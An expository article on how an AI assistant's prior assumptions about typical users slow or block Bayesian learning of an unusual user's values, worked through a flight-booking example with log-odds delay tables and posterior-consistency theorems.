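# How Assumptions About Typical Users Slow AI Assistants in Learning Unusual Users' Values

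## How an assistant learns one person's values

An AI assistant that books travel, sorts mail or recommends treatments for someone has to estimate what that person wants. Few people could write down their values completely, so economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that estimate values from behaviour, chiefly from choices. Nearly all of these methods start from assumptions about what people usually value. These assumptions make an assistant useful to most people from the first day, but they slow its learning about a person whose values are improbable under them, and under some conditions they stop that learning altogether.

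### From choices to values

Suppose an assistant books flights for a user who prefers long ones, but its designers expect 99 in 100 travellers to prefer short ones. The flight-booking task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where a program estimates a traveller's preferences from typed requests. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) removed the requests in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, so the assistant sees only which flight the user picks.

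In their version, a flight has four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), each on a scale from 0 to 1. A user is a set of four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on duration means a strong preference for short flights, and +1 a strong preference for long ones. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. This scoring rule is the user's reward function, which the assistant has to learn.

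To learn it from choices, the assistant also needs a choice model, an assumption about how values turn into choices. The simulated users of Qiu and colleagues always take the flight with the highest score. People are less orderly, and the usual way to allow for that is the softmax or Boltzmann formula, which economists know as the multinomial logit. For two flights A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it reads

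P(user picks A) = exp(b·r(A)) / [exp(b·r(A)) + exp(b·r(B))]

The number b measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At b = 0, the user picks either option with equal probability. As b grows, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1. These probabilities depend only on the product of b and the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving b leaves them unchanged. A value of b is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Designers often set b by hand, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate it along with the rewards.

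Suppose b = 2, and the assistant offers two flights that differ only in duration, one at each end of the scale. A user with weight +1 on duration picks the long flight with probability 0.88, while a user with weight −1 picks it with probability 0.12, by mistake or on a whim.

Now the user picks the long flight. Bayes' rule tells the assistant how to revise its probabilities:

P(values | choice) = P(choice | values) × P(values) / P(choice)

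P(values) is the prior, the probability the assistant gave to those values before it saw the choice. P(values | choice) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. In a simple case with only two kinds of user, the prior probability that this one likes long flights is 0.01. A user who likes long flights would make the observed choice with probability 0.88, and the other kind would make it with probability 0.12. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.0088 and 0.99 × 0.12 ≈ 0.119. The posterior for "likes long flights" is the first product divided by the sum of the two, or about 7%. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice.

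The choice multiplied the odds that the user prefers long flights by e², about 7.4. Had the two flights differed by only half the scale, the factor would have been 2.7 and the posterior under 3%. How much the assistant learns therefore depends on which flights it offers as well as which one the user picks.

### Why there has to be a prior

Learning from choices alone, without the 99-to-1 assumption, is difficult because a single choice fits many explanations. Qiu and colleagues illustrate their task with three flights: 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops for $100, about four and a half hours nonstop for $750, and about seven hours with one stop for $370. A user who takes the first may love long flights, but the low price seems a more likely reason. That judgment already relies on a prior. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls inferring rewards from behaviour an ill-posed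 problem, because infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

Seeing more of a user's choices helps an assistant, but users do not supply many. Qiu and colleagues' flight recommendation task has 624 possible users (five values for each of four weights, excluding the user who is indifferent to everything). Eighty of these have the same preferences as another user at half the strength and always choose the same flights, which leaves 544 distinct users. Five rounds of three flights each can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different sequences of choices, too few to distinguish all the users even if none of them makes a mistake. An assistant that applied Bayes' rule exactly, starting from equal probabilities for all 624, recommended the user's favourite flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

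Records of real people are not much longer. The seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards used by Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) in *Agentic-Priors* hold between six and seventeen choices per person. An assistant can ask more questions, but people soon reach their limit. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied decisions about prenatal testing, where a patient may care about more than 70 distinct outcomes, and pointed out that people tire, answer inconsistently and will not sit through an interview of several hours.

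Spreading probability evenly across users still builds in assumptions. If the assistant gives all 624 users equal probability, it starts with a 40% probability that the user prefers longer flights, which is a strong assumption about air travellers. Arcanjo and colleagues tested an "uninformed" prior, a bell curve centred on zero for every preference, on a Swiss survey about trains, cars and a proposed magnetic railway. Before seeing any choices, it predicted 26% of them correctly, compared with 35% for guessing. They explain that averaging over such a prior favours whichever alternative has the most extreme attributes.

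### Where the prior comes from

Designers can write the prior down. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir showed how to do this for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from someone's observed actions. Their choice model is the softmax formula, with the reward of a single option replaced by the total reward the person can expect after taking an action. They suggest a uniform prior for a designer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplace prior peaked at zero for problems where most situations matter little, and a prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few valuable goals. They also showed that an older algorithm with no explicit prior has an implicit one. They proved that it gives the same answer as their method with a Laplace prior, provided the observed person acts optimally and the record is complete.

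Researchers often choose a prior for convenience. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to medical records, uses a Gaussian prior with mean zero and unit variance "for simplicity" and notes that others could replace it. That choice is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but it is a weaker basis for judging what doctors want.

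Assistance games also use an explicitly written prior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. That function is drawn at random at the start from a distribution both players know, so the prior is correct by definition. If it assigns 1% to lovers of long flights, then 1% of users in the game love long flights, and a robot that serves them poorly at first is still doing the best it can on average. Real users are not drawn from the designers' distribution, so the prior may be wrong about how common such preferences are.

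The number of possible goals also affects how a designer writes a prior. Earlier studies of assistance games mostly had about ten possible goals or fewer, so a designer could check the probability of each. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has about 10⁴⁰⁰, also drawn from a predefined distribution. That is too many to check individually, so the designer writes a procedure that generates goals. Any goal the procedure seldom generates has a low prior probability, even if the designer never considered that goal.

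Assistance games also complicate the choice model, because a user who knows that the assistant is learning may choose in order to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human's best strategy can be to give up some reward now to convey more information. The user who loves long flights might once book a longer itinerary than they want, to teach the assistant that preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the robot's change of belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action it observes.

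Designers can fit the prior to data from other users instead of writing it themselves. Chajewska and colleagues proposed this for medicine, where research centres already had databases of how patients valued health outcomes. They suggested estimating how these valuations vary across patients and using that distribution as the prior for the next patient. The standard version today is the hierarchical model, which treats each user's values as a draw from a shared bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and spread from everyone's choices.

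Using London travel diaries, Arcanjo and colleagues found that a prior fitted to other users' data predicted 71% of new users' choices before they had made any, compared with 22% for an uninformed prior. The 71% figure is an average, however, and the test users came from the same survey as the users whose data was used to fit the prior. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models with Factorization for Content-Based Recommendation* (2014), a shared prior helps new users with little data but can distort the profiles of users with very different interests, because it pulls their estimates toward the average (statisticians call this shrinkage).

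Finally, an assistant may have a prior that nobody chose, as a by-product of training. A language model's travel recommendations to a stranger reflect the large amount of travel text it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues asked two older models to rate a user's likely preferences before any interaction. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2, a smaller model, put most of its probability on "no preference", except for a moderate leaning toward fewer stops. Such answers may not match the assumptions a model acts on, and Qiu and colleagues raise this doubt about Gemma. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later account of the work, describes untrained models as falling back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that every user wants the cheapest option.

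An implicit prior can be made at least partly explicit. Arcanjo and colleagues have a language model estimate, for example, how many francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour, then convert the answer into a prior that Bayes' rule can update. The centres of these priors were useful on all seven datasets, but the ranges the model gave were not. In tests on the Swiss survey, the researchers had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the assistant learned from choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad spread. Without that change, the prior would have given very little probability to the values of a traveller who was far from the model's estimate.

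### Unusual relative to what

Qiu and colleagues call the user who prefers longer flights "abnormal". The quotation marks are appropriate because 250 of their 624 simulated users, all equally common, prefer longer flights. The preference is abnormal only relative to a language model's prior, which favours short flights.

Here, an unusual user is one whose values have low probability under the learner's prior, regardless of how many such people exist. That probability can most easily differ from the actual frequency of those values when the prior is fitted to data. Arcanjo and colleagues state that past choices give an informative prior when the people who made them share the new user's population of preferences. Suppose 30 in 100 of a company's customers like long flights, but the company collected its data from business travellers, of whom 1 in 100 does. The assistant then starts by giving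 every customer a 1% chance of liking long flights, and 30% of them are unusual. The same can happen when a developer trains a model on the judgements of paid raters who differ from the eventual users. Conversely, a person with very rare tastes is not unusual to a learner whose prior spreads its probability evenly.

### Beliefs, defaults and delays

After the first long flight, the assistant in the example raised its probability for "likes long flights" from 1% to 7%. Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting on the mean of the posterior gives the smallest average loss. The mean weight on duration has moved from −0.98 to −0.86, which is still negative, so the assistant recommends a short flight again and the user cannot see that it has learned anything.

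It is useful to distinguish an assistant's beliefs about a user from its actions. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) measure a language model's beliefs about the user separately from its recommendations in the flight task. Many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation. They also found that the beliefs of a model trained on users' true choices contained more information than its recommendations used. A bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the model's beliefs about the user are wrong.

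A default action does not require any belief about the individual. A booking page that lists the shortest flight first does so for everyone, and a user who wants another flight scrolls down. In a more serious case described by Chajewska and colleagues, clinicians had often used a single "universal" set of valuations for all patients. This led them to recommend prenatal testing to all women above 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman regarded the risks of miscarriage and of Down's syndrome. A patient can solve the problem on that occasion by declining the test. A mistaken belief about a user is harder to override, because the assistant also uses it in decisions the user does not see, such as which flights to show at all.

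An assistant may correct its mistaken beliefs about a user late or not at all. If it gives the user's true values a prior probability of 1%, each clear choice of a long flight multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the assistant eventually learns those values. But if the prior is exactly zero, Bayes' rule keeps the probability at zero however many long flights the user chooses. An assistant with a zero prior therefore lacks posterior consistency, the guarantee that the posterior settles on the true values as evidence accumulates.

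Learning can also fail because the assistant does not apply Bayes' rule. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 thirty rounds with each user instead of five, its recommendations were no more accurate. In one case they traced, the user's preferences were far from the model's prior, and Gemma kept assigning high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already contradicted. A low prior alone would not explain this, because exact Bayesian updating would have ruled those functions out.

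An assistant that learns a user's values late can be little more useful to that user than one that never learns them. Someone who books six flights and then switches to another service gets only the assistant's first six estimates of what they want, so they don't benefit even if the seventh would have been right.

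## How long a low prior probability delays learning

The delay is easiest to calculate in logarithms. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at every choice, so the logarithm of the odds changes by addition. Write U for the unusual hypothesis ("likes long flights") and T for the typical one. After n choices,

ln(odds of U) = ln(prior odds of U) + sum over the n choices of ln[P(choice | U) / P(choice | T)]

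For an unusual user the first term is a debt, and each choice pays back part of it on average. The average payment is the KL divergence between the choices of the two kinds of user, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

K = sum over the possible choices of P(choice | U) × ln[P(choice | U) / P(choice | T)]

Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. The assistant reaches even odds after roughly

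n ≈ ln(prior odds against U) / K

choices, or never if the prior probability is exactly zero. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, apply Bayes' rule in the same way to an expert's fallible answers about causes and effects, and their program next asks whichever question it expects to be most informative.

At odds of 99 to 1 against U, the assistant needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to reach even odds. Suppose users who like long flights pick the long one 90% of the time and other users pick it 10% of the time. Each long pick then adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, and each short pick subtracts the same amount. For a user who likes long flights, the average gain is 1.76 nats per choice, so about 3 choices are enough. If the percentages are 60 and 40, the average gain is only 0.081 nats, and the assistant needs about 57 choices.

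| How often U and T pick the long flight | Nats per choice | Choices needed at 99 to 1 | Choices needed at a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.76 | 3 | 8 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.83 | 6 | 17 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.081 | 57 | 170 |

Lowering the prior from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the delay, while going from the top row to the bottom row multiplies it by 22. The same person can produce both rows. Someone who picks the long flight 90% of the time when the flights are at opposite ends of the duration scale will pick it only 60% of the time when they differ by a little under a fifth of the scale. For closely matched flights, the information from each choice falls with the square of the difference in duration, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the delay. A designer who worries about unusual users therefore has more to gain from looking at which choices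 the assistant sees than from arguing over whether the prior should be 1% or 0.1%.

The formula gives an average, but the number of choices needed varies widely by chance when choices are uninformative. In the 60–40 case, the user has to make twelve more long picks than short ones before the assistant revises its view of the user. That takes 60 choices on average, with a standard deviation of 38, and about one such user in eight needs more than 100.

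### How informative real choices are

People choose less consistently than the top row of the table assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a person picks the favoured answer with a fixed probability each time, 68% agreement implies a probability of 80%, which is the middle row. Agreement was 73.9% when people had first called one answer "much" better, which implies that an assistant starting at 99 to 1 would need about 4 choices. It was 58.6% when they had called one "slightly" better, and the assistant would then need about 13. The sample is small, and people may be somewhat more consistent than these figures suggest because a move to "about the same" was counted as a change of mind.

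These estimates are also optimistic, because they assume that the typical user wants exactly the opposite of what the unusual user wants. Users with different values often make the same choice, and then K is close to zero however consistent they are. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answers to identical cases about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient. But most people would choose that patient whatever weight they give to waiting time, obesity or children, so little can be learned about their values from that choice. Hard trade-offs are better for telling people's values apart, but people answer them less consistently.

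### Values on a scale

So far the user has been one of two kinds. More often the assistant estimates a quantity, such as how much a user cares about privacy, and its prior is a bell curve. Let the curve have its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let each observation equal the user's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. After n observations the assistant's estimate is

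estimate = [n / (n + 16)] × (average of the observations)

where 16 is the variance of the noise divided by that of the prior. For a user whose true value is 4, the expected shortfall is 64 / (n + 16). It starts at 4, is still 2 after 16 observations, and comes down to 0.5 only after 112. A user at 1 gets there after 16.

The log-odds formula explains the first part of this wait. Under the prior, the value 4 is 8 nats less probable than the value 0, and each observation adds half a nat of evidence for 4, so the two values reach even odds after 16 observations. At that point the estimate is 2, halfway between them. The other 96 observations are needed to distinguish 4 from 3 and 3.5, which is slow because neighbouring values predict nearly the same behaviour.

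The prior helps when the user is typical. For a user at 0, it halves the random error of the estimate after 16 observations. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the advantages of a prior, which prevents the learner from converging too fast by keeping a few data points from leading it away from the truth. The same effect that protects a user near the centre slows learning about the user at 4.

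The width of the prior matters more than the two-hypothesis case suggests. Halving its standard deviation quadruples the number of observations the assistant needs to give them the same combined weight. Arcanjo and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked a language model for the same traveller's preferences eight times and used the spread of its answers as the width of the prior. The resulting narrow prior predicted more accurately than a wider one before any choices and after one, but less accurately after six. By then its log-loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what the traveller chose) was 0.765, against 0.624 for the wider prior.

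### Assumed links between preferences

Assistants usually treat preferences as related. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. The system asks a new user five questions and infers the preferences it didn't ask about. With simulated users, its answers matched 80.8% of what those users wanted, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning.

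Assumed correlations between traits slow learning about users who combine preferences that rarely go together. Suppose an assistant believes that traits A and B, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.8. A user scores 1 on A and −2 on B. Before the assistant learns anything about the user, it expects a score of 0 on B, so the true score is 2 standard deviations away. After it correctly learns that the user scores 1 on A, it expects 0.8 on B, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the true score is 2.8 / 0.6 ≈ 4.7 standard deviations away. With the same noisy observations as before, the assistant would have needed 48 of them to bring its expected error on B down to 0.5, but it needs about 205 once it knows the user's true score on A.

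If the correlation really is 0.8, such users are very rare and the assistant is right to give them a low prior probability. But the assistant may be exaggerating the correlation. If the true figure were 0.4, the same user would be only 2.6 standard deviations from the expected value.

Language models exaggerate such links when they simulate survey respondents. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, sex, race, education and politics of real respondents and had them answer the same surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the respondents' own. GPT-6.1-Sol's were the most correlated, although it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026)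 found that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in models' simulated answers. Those shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.12 and 0.82, so the 0.8 in the example is not far-fetched. Larger models did no better than small ones.

Playing a respondent differs from learning about a user, and an assistant might drop a stereotype once the user contradicts it. Some older evidence suggests that models don't do this readily. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that the models tested were 9.7% less steerable toward personas whose traits seldom occur together in survey data, meaning they took on the requested views less reliably.

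### Counting the poor recommendations

A delay matters because the assistant can give the user poor recommendations in the meantime. Suppose an assistant recommends whichever flight it thinks the user more probably wants, starting from odds of 99 to 1 against the user liking long flights. In the 90–10 case, a user who does like long flights receives about 4 poor recommendations. In the 60–40 case, the user receives about 70, of which 60 come before the assistant first switches to recommending long flights and 10 come later, when the user happens to choose several short flights and the assistant switches back.

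The 70 cases are less serious if each involves two flights of nearly equal length. They are just as serious as the 4 cases if the assistant learns from weak signals, such as which listings the user glances at, and then chooses between flights that differ in length by six hours.

However, the low prior reduces poor recommendations for typical users. In the 90–10 case, an assistant that started at even odds would make an average of 0.8 poor recommendations per user, whether typical or unusual, because it would often lack evidence or be misled by a stray choice. An assistant that starts at 99 to 1 makes almost none for typical users and about 4 for unusual ones, five times as many as unusual users would get at even odds. If 1% of users are in fact unusual, the average across all users falls from 0.8 to 0.04. If 30% of users like long flights and the designers wrongly set the prior at 1%, the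 average rises to 1.2 and the prior does harm overall. The two starting points do equally well when about 20% of users are unusual.

Hutter (2007) reviews a general limit on such losses in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Suppose a user always chooses according to fixed values, and an assistant gives those values a prior probability of 1%. The assistant's shortfall on each choice is 1 minus the probability it gave to what the user chose. These shortfalls add up to at most ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, however many choices the user makes.

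A similar argument limits the number of wrong predictions. When the assistant mispredicts a choice between two options, it has given the user's actual choice a probability of at most one half. The product of the probabilities it gave to all the actual choices cannot fall below 1%, because the true hypothesis started with 1% of the weight and predicted every choice with certainty. Seven wrong predictions would bring the product below 1%, so the assistant can make at most six, however many other hypotheses it considers. At a prior of one in a million, the limit is 19. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that error bounds of this kind cannot be improved in general.

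### When a logarithm is too long

Defenders of strong priors can fairly reply that the delay is short, because it grows only logarithmically as the prior probability falls. If someone books two flights a month and chooses as in the 90–10 case, the assistant will be well informed about their preferences within a few months, even if its designers thought such people were one in a million.

The reply is weaker when the prior is a bell curve, because the prior probability then falls rapidly with distance from the center. Compared with a user at 0, the assistant needs 8 more nats of evidence to overcome the prior for a user at 4, and 32 more for a user at 8.

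It also assumes that evidence arrives whatever the assistant does. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied a learner that sees only the results of its own picks and chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, a method called Thompson sampling. In the worst case they constructed, one option gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so picking it teaches the learner nothing. Such an assistant learns only when it recommends a long flight, and at a prior of 1% it does so about once in a hundred rounds at first. Liu and Li proved that the total loss over T rounds can then grow as √(T/p), where p is the prior probability of the truth. Lowering p from 1% to one in a million multiplies √(T/p) by 100 but only triples the logarithm. An assistant that can also watch the user choose freely avoids this worst case.

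Many assistants see too few of a user's choices to overcome even a short delay. *P-GenRM* (2026), a model that scores answers for individual users, uses three past preferences per person because its accuracy rose from 60% with one to 73% with three and did not improve with a fourth. Three choices are just about enough at 90–10. At 60–40, even three long picks in a row raise the probability of "likes long flights" from 1% to only 3%. The five questions that Bose and colleagues allow would not help much more, and they have to cover fifteen possible preferences.

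The other limit is the harm done while the assistant is still learning. Someone who receives four unwanted flight suggestions loses a minute or two. If the patients in Keswani and colleagues' scenarios were real, a policy that needed six decisions to learn its community's values would have given some of those six kidneys to the wrong person. Chajewska and colleagues studied decisions about prenatal testing, which a woman makes once in a pregnancy, so an assistant that would understand her only by the fourth decision is of no use to her.

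## Users whose values the prior rules out

The delays calculated so far are all finite because in each case the assistant started by giving the user's true values a nonzero probability. An assistant that starts by giving them a probability of zero never learns them, no matter how much evidence it sees.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted people to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese. If they gave it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would fail to convince them. Only logical truths, such as 2 + 2 = 4, are exempt from the rule.

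Few designers would deliberately assign zero prior probability to a kind of user, but it is easier to do so by accident, by limiting the range of a parameter or the list of features an assistant can consider.

### What eventual learning means

Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, define posterior consistency for a true value and a prior taken together. Take any interval around the true value θ₀, however narrow, and call it B. The pair is consistent if

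P(θ lies in B | first n choices) → 1 as n grows

with probability 1 when the choices really come from θ₀. The same assistant can therefore be consistent for one traveller and inconsistent for the next. The definition sets no deadline, so all the slow cases above count as successes. It also needs a small adjustment for reward functions, because several of them can produce identical behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show for the standard choice models. The most an assistant can do is to settle on the group that contains the true one.

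### A weight that may not be positive

Suppose the designer of the flight assistant is sure that nobody wants a longer flight, and so restricts the weight on duration to values from −1 to 0, all equally probable. The user's true weight is +1. As before, b = 2 and each choice is between flights at opposite ends of the duration scale, so a user with weight w picks the long flight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). The last column of the table gives the KL divergence from the user's real choices, which measures how much worse each weight predicts those choices than the true weight does.

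| Weight on duration | Predicted share of long picks | Nats lost per choice |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (true, but excluded) | 88% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 27% | 0.83 |
| −1 | 12% | 1.52 |

Every permitted weight is wrong, but zero fits the user's choices best. Each choice adds an average of 0.5 nats to the log odds of a weight of 0 against one of −0.5, so the posterior concentrates at the edge of the permitted range. After 100 typical choices, its mean is about −0.013, and 95% of its probability lies between −0.04 and 0. The assistant is then almost certain that the user does not care how long a flight is, and further choices make it more certain.

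An indifferent user would pick the long flight 88 or more times in 100 with a probability of about one in a million billion. Such an unlikely result ought to be a warning, but Bayes' rule only compares the permitted hypotheses with one another, and all the others predicted the choices even worse than indifference did. The losses also grow without limit. A prior probability of 1% on the weight +1 would have capped them at 4.6 nats in total. The restricted assistant loses at least 0.33 nats per choice on average and passes that total within 15 choices.

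For this user, an assistant that ignores duration is better than one that insists on short flights. The damage can be worse when features vary together. Suppose that every long flight on offer is also cheaper, by the full width of the price scale, and that the user does not care about price. A weight of 0 on duration and −1 on price then predicts the user's choices perfectly, so the assistant concludes that the user is thrifty, and nothing in the record contradicts this. When a long, expensive flight and a short, cheap one later appear together, the assistant expects the user to take the long one with probability 0.12, but the true probability is 0.88. The designer restricted only the duration weight, but that restriction led the assistant to a false belief about the price weight.

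*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a learner with no correct hypothesis ends up confined to a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. That set depends on the model, the support of the prior and how the observations really arise. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives a modern form of the result, in which the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In the table, the point with the smallest divergence is zero.

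The set can contain more than one point, and Berk showed by example that the posterior need not settle on any distribution over them. This happens in the flight task under a different restriction. Suppose the designer assumes that everyone has strong feelings about duration and allows only the weights −1 and +1, but the user is indifferent. Both weights then fit the user equally badly. Each choice moves the log odds by 2 nats, up or down with equal probability, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 choices, there is a 76% chance that the assistant is more than 99.9% certain of one of the two wrong weights. Given enough time, it will switch to the other weight and back again, indefinitely. This could not have happened if the designer had allowed every weight in between. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that the posterior does settle under mild assumptions for exponential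 models, a family that includes the softmax formula.

### Doob's guarantee and its exception

Joseph Doob published a theorem in 1949 that seems to imply that such failures hardly ever occur. He only outlined the proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the details. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes only that different values lead to different probabilities of the observations. Under these assumptions, if the user's values are drawn at random from the prior, the posterior concentrates on those values with probability 1.

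The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian assistant's current estimate is always its best forecast of its later estimate. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale, and martingales of this kind converge. An infinite record of choices would also show how often the user makes each choice, and those frequencies identify the user's values, so the estimates converge to the truth.

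The theorem's weakness is its assumption that the user's values are drawn from the prior. For a fixed user, it guarantees consistency except on a set of values with prior probability zero, and under the sign restriction every positive weight belongs to such a set. The theorem still holds for that assistant, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will learn the values of a user who likes long flights. Miller mentions an extreme case raised by the theorem's critics, in which the prior puts all its probability on a single point. This prior satisfies Doob's conditions, but the posterior is inconsistent at every other point.

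Whether this matters depends on what the prior represents. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman (1963) calls Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature selects the true value at random with known probabilities, as in the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Freedman argues that it becomes important to know where the method fails if a statistician has chosen the prior for convenience, which is how most assistants' priors are chosen.

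Doob's theorem still offers some protection, because it allows learning to fail only on a set of values with prior probability zero. That set cannot contain a value with a prior probability of one in a million, so an assistant with a finite list of user types will eventually recognise every type on the list. Miller adds that if a user's values consist of finitely many numbers, and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set also has zero volume. But the designer cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given user's values belong to that set.

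*On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) describes a case where the estimate fails because the prior gives zero probability to a single value. An unknown quantity θ lies between 1 and 2, and the prior on it is uniform. The observations are spread evenly between 0 and 2/θ, except when θ is exactly 1, when they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the true value is 1, all the observations fall below 1. Apart from 1 itself, values of θ near 2 fit these observations best, so the estimate converges to 2, the far end of the range. Giving the value 1 a positive prior probability fixes the problem.

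### A condition for one user at a time

Schwartz also found that the posterior concentrates around a particular user's values if two conditions hold, both of which a designer can check. First, for every δ > 0, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is less than δ. Second, for any neighbourhood of the true value, there must be statistical tests that, with enough data, reliably distinguish the true value from all values outside that neighbourhood.

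In the flight task, the best weight the prior permitted was 0.33 nats away from the user's. For any δ below 0.33, the prior gives the neighbourhood no probability, so the condition fails. Weights between 0.8 and 1.2 are all within about 0.01 nats of the user's. A prior that gave them a very low but positive density would satisfy the condition, and the assistant would learn, though perhaps slowly.

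Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) gives the example of data drawn from an interval of known width but unknown position. Any error about the position makes the KL divergence infinite, so no prior can satisfy the condition, yet the posterior still converges to the correct interval.

In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) used Schwartz's theorem to prove what they describe as the first such guarantee for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner has records of earlier experts with known reward functions, such as clinicians whose notes state the goals of treatment. It uses kernel density estimation to estimate how probable an action is under a given reward function from what experts with similar reward functions did. As the records of both the earlier experts and the new one grow without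 limit, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the new expert's true one.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible reward functions is closed and bounded, which supplies the tests that Schwartz's theorem requires. Its more important assumption is that the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true reward function. The theorem thus guarantees that the learner will come to understand any user its prior has not excluded. A designer who worries about unusual users wants to know whether the prior has excluded them, but the theorem assumes that it has not.

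An expert can also be left out at an earlier step. Mandyam and colleagues' method requires the known reward functions to cover the space of possibilities well enough. If no earlier clinician had aims like the new clinician's, the learner has no good basis for judging what someone with those aims would do, whatever its prior.

In the small test grids, a restricted range of rewards sometimes does less harm than it appears to. Each square's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the prior excludes negative rewards. But if the task cannot end early, someone who dislikes one square behaves exactly like someone who likes all the others equally, and the prior includes the second person. It still excludes people whose rewards for two squares differ by more than 1. When flights differed only in duration, the prior had no such equivalent for the user who preferred long ones, because no permitted weight predicted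 that preference.

### Priors that seem to exclude nothing

Giving some probability to every region of possible values is enough when each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, like a choice among three flights. Freedman showed that in this case the posterior is consistent exactly for the values in the prior's support. (For a continuous quantity, these are the values around which every interval has some probability.) Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, strengthened the result for a die with any finite number of sides. They showed that if a prior gives enough probability to every reasonable region, the posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies for every possible sequence of throws.

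The guarantee no longer holds when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman proved that, for any true distribution that gives infinitely many outcomes positive probability and any wrong distribution, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but leads the learner to the wrong distribution. In one example the outcomes are the positive whole numbers, which could represent the lengths of a traveller's stays in days. Each day the traveller goes home with probability 1/4, so the average stay is four days. The learner becomes certain that the daily probability is 3/4 and the average stay is a day and a third.

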